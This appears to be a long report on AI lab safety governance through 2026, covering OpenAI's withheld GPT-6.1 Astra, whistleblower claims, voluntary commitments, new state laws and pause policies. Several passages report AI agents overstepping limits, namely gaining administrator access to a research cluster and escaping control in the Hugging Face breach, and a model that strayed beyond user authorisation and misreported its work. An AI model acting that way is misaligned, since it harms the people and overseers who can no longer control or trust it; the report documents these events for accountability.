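In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest recent case of a lab holding back a model. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for how it reported its work to them. It was better than earlier models at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope.

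The decision had a real downside for OpenAI, but the company has not disclosed who made it or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it. Neither of the faults Jain named is one of the framework's capability thresholds, so the decision may not have followed the framework's procedure. It was also easier to make because OpenAI had begun selling GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so customers still had a new model to use.

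KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* called OpenAI's decision a rare instance of a major developer pulling a release for safety reasons. It also noted that Anthropic had earlier withheld its Mythos model because it was too good at finding software flaws. Anthropic released a version of Mythos several months later. No comparable decision by Google DeepMind's councils seems to be public.

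In both cases the company announced a decision that its safety staff and executives apparently agreed on. Safety staff would show they have authority of their own if they stopped a release that executives wanted. The closest evidence on record is Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI twice received formal requests for a delay, but those came from the board's committee, not from safety staff.

### Inside research or separate from it

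Chen has a reasonable answer to people who see the July reorganisation as a demotion. In his memo, which Wired obtained, he wrote that OpenAI was training models in quicker succession and had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wants safety staff to help shape models and launches earlier and more directly. A researcher who helps plan a model's training might prevent a problem that a separate team, first seeing the model a week before launch, could respond to only by delaying the launch. In that respect, Chen's plan is closer to what Yudkowsky wanted.

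Critics argue that a team inside research has less leverage to delay a product. Glaese is now responsible for both progress and safety, so she may settle conflicts between them herself before Altman or the board hears of them. When OpenAI moved Superalignment's researchers into its research arm in 2024, Holmes, a reporter at The Information, thought critics had good reason to be sceptical, partly because the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power.

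A lab could have most of its safety researchers work inside the research teams while a few people with a veto report to the board. The Safety Advisory Group could fill that role if the chief executive lost his power to appoint its members and override its decisions.

It would help show who is right about the July change to know how often safety staff changed a training plan even when that meant giving up some speed or performance, how many of the advisory group's recommendations leadership rejected, and whether OpenAI or somebody else found the serious faults first. OpenAI could publish all of these as plain numbers without revealing anything about its models. The number of blocked releases won't settle the question because it will be low whether staff fix most problems early, as Chen expects, or nobody is in a position to block a model, as the critics argue.

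The early signs slightly favour Chen. Since the reorganisation, OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra and accepted new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin. But it did both soon after an embarrassing breach, when caution was also good public relations. A harder test would be whether OpenAI held back a release it badly needed in a year when nothing had gone wrong.

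## What former OpenAI employees said, and how far it holds up

OpenAI doesn't publish figures on how often its leaders overrule safety staff, so much of what outsiders know about such disputes comes from people who have left. Some of them testified under oath about things they had seen, while others repeated what colleagues believed. These are their five most serious claims about how the company behaved:

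| Claim | Who made it | Under oath? | First-hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI threatened leavers' equity to keep them quiet | Daniel Kokotajlo and other leavers | Mostly not | Yes |
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | William Saunders | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI put launches ahead of safety testing | Saunders and unnamed employees | Saunders only | Partly |
| Microsoft used GPT-4 in Bing before a safety review | Kokotajlo, then Rosie Campbell | Campbell only | Kokotajlo no, Campbell unclear |
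| Altman misled the board | Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Partly | Yes |

### The exit agreements

The first claim is the best documented. On 17 May 2024 Vox described the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many people was worth millions of dollars. A termination letter gave them 60 days to sign a release of claims. Business Insider reported that an employment lawyer had told Vox that threatening to take away vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

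Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. The New York Times put the equity he expected to lose at about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. Since he was willing to give up that much to be able to criticise the company, he probably wasn't motivated by money, though his criticisms could still be wrong.

Altman apologised the day after the Vox story. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he "did not know this was happening". Vox then published leaked company papers, including incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 with Altman's signature. The incorporation documents set up the company that holds employees' equity, and gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel that equity or stop former employees from selling it. Other senior executives had also signed papers, and the leaked documents showed a pattern of high-pressure tactics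 to get departing employees to sign, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI reversed itself within a week of the first story. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the ban on criticism. In June it agreed to let them sell shares on the same terms as current staff.

The former employees were right about the terms, and OpenAI conceded it. How much Altman knew is still disputed. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, since chief executives sign many long documents. But if he hadn't, he didn't know how his own company was silencing its former safety staff, which is also worrying. Todor Markov, a former employee who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman in a 2025 court declaration of lying to staff about what he had known, but no court has ruled on the accusation.

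Whistleblowers also alleged in a July 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. In a follow-up letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked, among other things, how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and how often the company had allowed it. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make these disclosures. The SEC has not made any outcome public.

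### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, Right to Warn. They asked AI companies to stop punishing criticism about risk and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after those routes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should protect trade secrets. Saunders, one of the signatories, later distinguished these from other confidential information in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, writing that much of what a company keeps confidential, such as internal discussions or details of its safety systems, would give a competitor no advantage.

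Sceptics noticed how little the signatories alleged. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint, a second-hand one, in Kokotajlo's accompanying interview with the New York Times. It also acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might have stopped them from saying more. OpenAI was already lifting those terms, so readers could test this explanation by waiting to see whether the signatories said more. Three months later, Saunders gave the Senate some specifics.

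### Whether engineers could steal the models

Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on the alignment team that became Superalignment, and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony*, Saunders (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods he "or hundreds of other engineers" could have bypassed the access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The witnesses testified under oath (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

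This is probably the most useful statement any former employee has made, because Saunders was describing his own access. A lab in that condition would fall short of RAND's SL3, which requires protection against disgruntled employees. He didn't claim that anyone had used the weaknesses, and OpenAI may have fixed them after he left. The company's internal controls were still inadequate two years later, in 2026, when agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, though the agents may have exploited different flaws.

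OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, also a Superalignment researcher, along with a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. In a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent directors a memo calling the company's security badly inadequate against foreign spies, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was part of the reason for firing him. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers. OpenAI replied that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

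Saunders's testimony supports what Aschenbrenner said about security, but it doesn't help establish why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. The public has only Aschenbrenner's and the company's accounts of the firing.

The three dismissals of autumn 2026 led to a similar dispute, but an investigator could check more of it. OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI's security staff looked through their phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal. Mikita Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly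 opening an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she reported the mistake at once.

An authorisation and a request to remove access would normally leave written records, and OpenAI has published neither. Because the messages were deleted, however, nobody can fully confirm what the researchers told Greenblatt. He and all three researchers deny leaking anything confidential. OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved app but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings.

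### Hurried tests and a review that came too late

In his resignation posts in May 2024, Jan Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities rather than any particular test. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders for some time and that his team had been "sailing against the wind". Altman publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

A more specific accusation followed in July, when the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet its own May launch date. According to Grassley's letter, several employees told the paper that the company had "squeezed" or "skirted" its safety procedures. OpenAI said that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. Five other senators demanded information about OpenAI's safety practices, according to DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI’s safety and governance after whistleblower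 claims* (2024).

Saunders testified that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", but he gave no example, and testing new models was not his team's job. Toner (2024) said in *Written testimony* for the same hearing that launch dates decide how much safety work gets done "in some companies", but she did not name OpenAI. The best evidence about GPT-4o therefore comes from people whose names and roles are not public. The Financial Times' 2025 report that testers were getting days instead of months makes their account more believable.

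In November 2026, California's attorney general made a broader version of the accusation in court, suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

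The claim about Bing has gained the most support over time. In 2024, Kokotajlo said only that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its search engine without proper testing, and Microsoft denied it. Two years later, Rosie Campbell testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial* (2026). Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, so she was there at the time. Microsoft would bear most of the blame for such a deployment, but it would also mean that the board couldn't stop OpenAI's largest investor from using a model before evaluation.

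### What Altman told the directors

Toner gave her fullest account of Altman's dismissal in a podcast in May 2024. She accused him of withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events at the company and in some cases "outright lying". She said, for example, that he hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

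Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, replied that WilmerHale's review had found the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. That finding doesn't really contradict Toner, who complained that the directors couldn't believe what Altman told them, but it does make Altman's dismissal weak evidence that OpenAI's products were dangerous.

Later testimony made her account more credible. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and that he was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But Murati was describing how he treated executives, not whether he misled the board.

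The supporting witnesses are also less independent of one another than they look. Ilya Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. In an October 2025 deposition, he said most of its screenshots had come from Murati. Toner's examples about the Startup Fund and ChatGPT's launch are therefore especially valuable, because they concern what the directors themselves did or didn't hear.

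### Warnings about the future

Some former staff have mainly offered forecasts. When Miles Brundage left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. In January 2025, Steven Adler, who had led safety work there, said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI. He later called on OpenAI to publish figures over time to support its claim that it had reduced the mental-health risks of ChatGPT.

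Kokotajlo spoke by video at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026 and asked AI companies to be more transparent and to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Experience at a lab informs such forecasts but doesn't make them firsthand evidence. Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI two and a half years earlier, so what he saw there predates all of its current models.

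Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Morgan Dwyer, representing OpenAI, testified under oath at the hearing that the company had strong policies against retaliation. She also said that she had not been involved in firing the three researchers and didn't know whether they were fired for sharing information. Her answer is evidence of what the policies say, but it provides almost no evidence of whether OpenAI followed them.

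### Leavers, rivals and people who stay

People who resign over safety are not a random sample of staff. Platformer wrote in 2024 that most employees seemed content and that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after. Some critics have also gone to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned, and Sutskever and Murati each founded an AI company. Campbell was a witness for Musk, who owns a rival lab.

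Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton both signed the "Right to Warn" letter, the brief that twelve former employees filed in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, and the open letter to the attorneys general that month. In the brief, the former employees accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them, Fortune reported. Because the three documents contain related arguments from some of the same people, they don't count as separate confirmation.

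The bias in OpenAI's favor is at least as strong. Joshua Achiam, who testified while still an OpenAI employee, confirmed under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). All four people who signed "Right to Warn" while working at OpenAI did so anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. Many former employees also still hold OpenAI shares and would lose money if their criticism damaged the company.

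Motives matter less when both sides accept a witness's evidence. OpenAI played recorded testimony from Murati and McCauley to show that its leaders had believed they needed huge outside investment. It could still dispute what the two women said about Altman, but it could not easily dismiss them as hostile and wholly unreliable.

### What whistleblower law covers

"Right to Warn" complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, while many AI risks break no law. California partly closed this gap with the same law that allows fines for violating a safety framework. Since January 2026, the law has protected certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

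The protection applies only to employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices that the weights are easy to steal may not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The letter's main requests included protection for people who go to the press, which the law doesn't provide. New York's general labour law also protects former employees and contractors, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

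No report made through California's AI law has become public. The attorney general must start publishing anonymised yearly summaries in 2027, which should show whether anyone is making such reports. His suit against OpenAI quotes a warning from current and former employees, but the breach came to light through Hugging Face and OpenAI. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that New York's council is considering a stronger incentive, which would give whistleblowers a share of the fines when an AI company breaks the law. That might persuade an employee with millions of dollars in equity to come forward, but only about conduct that is already illegal.

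## Did companies keep the promises of 2023 and 2024?

Most of the promises AI companies made to governments in 2023 and 2024 were voluntary, so breaking them was usually legal. Academics and watchdog groups later used public documents to check what the companies had done. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have since made some of the promises legally binding.

### What the companies promised

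Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, but xAI never did. The signatories promised to test their own models by attacking them (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could do and how they had tested them. The last two commitments, to study risks to society and to use AI on society's biggest problems, were much vaguer.

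For the first seven companies, the promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

Four developers also promised at the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

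Governments asked for more definite promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and a few others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why, so rewriting a pause commitment does not automatically break the Seoul promise.

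### Scoring the White House pledges

The main study of the 2023 pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. A company scored one point on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

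OpenAI scored highest with 83%, then Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon got 67%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Neighbours in the top four are one indicator apart, so their order could easily have been different. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed on 76% of the scores before discussing the rest. That is only moderately good for yes-or-no judgements, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time.

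Weight security had the worst result, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen companies, including Meta, got nothing for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two points out of three, and only Anthropic had described a programme to detect insider threats. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. Five companies with at most two points each could average no more than 21%.)

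A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a company's weights unprotected. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and a full description of a lab's defences would help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

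The same method can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that made no audio or images got full marks automatically. Companies also got credit for a good step even when their other behaviour worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected.

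Only Google and Inflection, a small chatbot company, got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't, though they had the highest scores overall. They were the only two companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The study is good evidence of which promises companies could document, but OpenAI's score of 83% doesn't mean it kept 83% of its promises.

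### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul deadline is easier to check, because a company either published a framework or didn't. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* collects the documents. This is how the sixteen original signatories did:

| First published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Naver |
| Early February 2025, just before the deadline | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, and xAI (a draft) |
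| Nothing by SaferAI's 2025 review | IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Magic and Nvidia, which joined the pledge later, also published frameworks. The Seoul summit didn't prompt the first three frameworks, but it very likely helped prompt the six that appeared within days of the deadline.

The Seoul pledges called for more than publishing a document. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the pledges, concluded that most signatories had not met every component. Among them it named Meta and xAI, even though both had published documents, as well as Mistral, which had not.

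Four of the twelve frameworks that METR compared had no condition for halting development, although the promise to halt was the strongest part of the Seoul pledge. Without a stated condition, outsiders could not tell when that promise applied, even though the four companies could say that they were still bound by the pledge they had signed.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A product director, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a six-page card in mid-April and a fuller version at the end of the month.

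By then anyone with a free Google account could use the model. The "experimental" label described Google's plans for the product and had little to do with how many people might misuse it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by outside testers.

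Neither set of commitments gave a deadline for documenting a model, and Google did publish the card before general availability in June, as Doshi had said it would. Google can therefore argue that it kept to the wording of the commitments, but its case that it fulfilled their purpose is much weaker, because outsiders need the test results when a model comes out, while there is still time to object.

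OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and never published a system card for it. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one. A month later, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

OpenAI's answer is better than Google's, because the White House promise covered only models more powerful than earlier ones, and OpenAI already had stronger models than GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 was better at coding than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and could take in far more text at once. OpenAI also decided for itself that these improvements didn't matter for safety, and outsiders would normally look for the evidence in a system card. Both disputes came after the period that Wang and colleagues studied, so they didn't affect either company's score.

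### How promises became duties

The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations covered the same issues. Three sets of rules now do so in part:

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | AI Act and its Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| In force | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who sees the safety framework | The EU's AI Office | The public | The public |
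| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European code is still voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign it. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the act. A company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show this some other way.

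SB 53 is closest to the Seoul commitments. A large developer must publish a framework, follow it, and not make misleading statements about its compliance. It must also publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model, which addresses most of the Gemini dispute. The law exempts access that a company gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could again argue that a release was "experimental", but this would be hard to argue for a model in a free consumer app.

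The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so a developer can't exempt a model just because the developer has a better one. However, outsiders rarely know how much computing power the developer used to train either model.

SB 53 leaves the content of the framework to the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. It treats the law as a way to collect evidence for later rules, and recommends that California strengthen its ability to assess models and make sure it learns of serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends compulsory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish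 Line* (Winshell, 2025) gives a less flattering explanation, reporting that lawmakers weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

Both explanations are probably true. It makes sense not to write today's safety methods into law. But a company with a vague framework has less to violate, so the law gives companies a reason to promise less.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that its own framework required at that level, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety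 research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can work by itself for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this in tests, and that experts including its Safety Advisory Group had agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

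OpenAI gave this explanation in the document released with the model, though it may well have meant the rule this way from the start. It also admits that it has no definitive test for the autonomy on which the exception depends. SB 53 allows a company to amend its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons, so OpenAI could have fixed the wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

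The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No SB 53 penalty against OpenAI or anyone else seems to have become public by December 2026.

### California turns to older laws

The Hugging Face breach was far more serious than the Codex dispute, yet it fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A loss of control is reportable under the law only if it causes death or injury, and the agents were still in an internal test.

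In August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI deserves credit for the request, especially since it had opposed an earlier, stricter bill. But its definition of that conduct is narrow and would not cover an agent that took over only OpenAI's own systems, as some did in July.

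California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the breach that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office said it was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Separately, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported that fifteen states had demanded more transparency from OpenAI (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

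California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under laws much older than SB 53. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. Under the second claim, he argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying that tests took place in secure environments under constant oversight. If a court agrees, a lab could be liable for falsely describing its safeguards even when no AI law required them.

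Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office and will continue to. A court could settle the dispute fairly easily by comparing the subpoenas with what OpenAI handed over.

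Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that the state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 or so times OpenAI admits losing control of its agents as one violation, the total would be about $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. The total would be far higher if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to and to set up proper monitoring and secure test environments. An order to improve monitoring and testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the fines, because the company would have to answer to a judge if its sandboxes failed again.

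## Would a lab pause? Written promises and actual stops

A promise to pause is the most expensive one in a safety framework to keep. It is also fairly easy to take back, because both the Seoul pledge and California's SB 53 let a company change its framework if it publishes its reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally by mid-2026. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic still stopped parts of their work several times.

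### How the promises changed

A pause commitment needs to specify what triggers the pause, what work stops, and who decides. The companies mostly leave the decision to the executives and committees that approve releases. Their policies differ more on the trigger, on what stops, and on how far rivals' behaviour can excuse the company from pausing.

| Policy | What triggers a stop | What stops | What rivals' conduct changes |
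|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Safeguards lag behind the model's level of danger | Training of more powerful models, release, or both | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A serious risk of catastrophe while Anthropic has a significant lead | Development, for a time | Without the lead, no promise to pause |
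| OpenAI, 2023 | A model still rates "High" or "Critical" after safeguards | Release at "High"; further development at "Critical" | Nothing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards are insufficient for the model's level | Release at "High"; development at "Critical" | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Available safeguards may not be enough | Possibly release or development | Google may not follow the framework if other developers don't adopt similar rules |
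| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Development | A model is not unique if a rival's can do the same |

The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made a pause almost automatic. If the company's models became dangerous faster than it could protect them, it had to stop scaling up until its safeguards caught up. Under version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported at the time. The promise therefore lapses in a close race, when a lab has the most reason to rush. Anthropic may rarely have a significant lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

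OpenAI attached more conditions to its competitor clause. Before relaxing its requirements, it would have to confirm that a rival had really changed the risks, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

Google DeepMind weakened its promise about pausing. In 2024 it wrote that it "would" pause release or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. By February 2025 it said only that its response "may" include a pause.

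Under Meta's wording, the trigger is met only if its model uniquely enables an attack. If somebody else has already released a model that can help with the same attack, the trigger is not met, even without a separate exception for competitors.

These clauses also mean that one lab can weaken several others' promises at once by releasing a dangerous model with poor safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its requirements, Meta's next model may no longer count as unique, and Anthropic may have lost its lead.

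Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called this retreat a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute has asked Anthropic to reverse its February change and Google DeepMind to reverse its own "backsliding". The charge is fair, because a written commitment to pause is meant to bind a company when it has persuasive commercial reasons to continue, and a company in a close race will always have such reasons.

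### Anthropic's case against stopping alone

Anthropic argues in its defence that if the most careful lab pauses alone, less careful ones will keep developing the technology and reach dangerous capabilities first. The lab that paused would meanwhile have older models to study, less revenue to spend on safety research and less influence over the rest of the industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks Anthropic influences other companies. Job candidates tell the companies they turn down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He argues that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. He considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build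 it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Roger Dearnaley put rough numbers on the argument in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk. He supposed that things would go well 80% of the time if Anthropic moved quickly and 60% of the time if any other lab did, and wrote that those odds make stopping alone a bad bet.

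How much harm a lab does by pausing alone depends on how long it pauses. Suppose Anthropic has an even chance of building very powerful AI before its rivals, and the odds of a good outcome are 80% if Anthropic is first and 60% if a rival is. The overall odds are then 70%. If a year's pause cut Anthropic's chance of being first to 20%, the overall odds would fall to 68%, even if Anthropic used the year to make its own AI perfectly safe. If a six-week pause cut that chance only to 48%, it would improve the overall odds as long as it raised Anthropic's own odds from 80% to 81%. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning that rules out a long pause by one lab can easily support a short one.

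The argument has two other weaknesses. Any lab can believe it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will stop. The argument also treats rivals' behaviour as fixed, although Amodei's strategy depends on rivals copying what Anthropic does. If rivals would copy a new safety test, some of them might also copy a pause.

Zvi Mowshowitz asks in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* why Amodei is confident that Anthropic would notice if it could no longer build AI safely, and whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined. Two of Amodei's reasons against pausing, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe, would apply even then. So it is unclear whether rivals are what prevent Anthropic from supporting a halt.

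### What the companies stopped in 2026

Companies use the word "pause" for very different things, from delaying a product launch by a week to halting training. Pauses can be compared by what prompted them, how much work they covered, how long they lasted, what the company gave up, who imposed them, and whether rivals also stopped.

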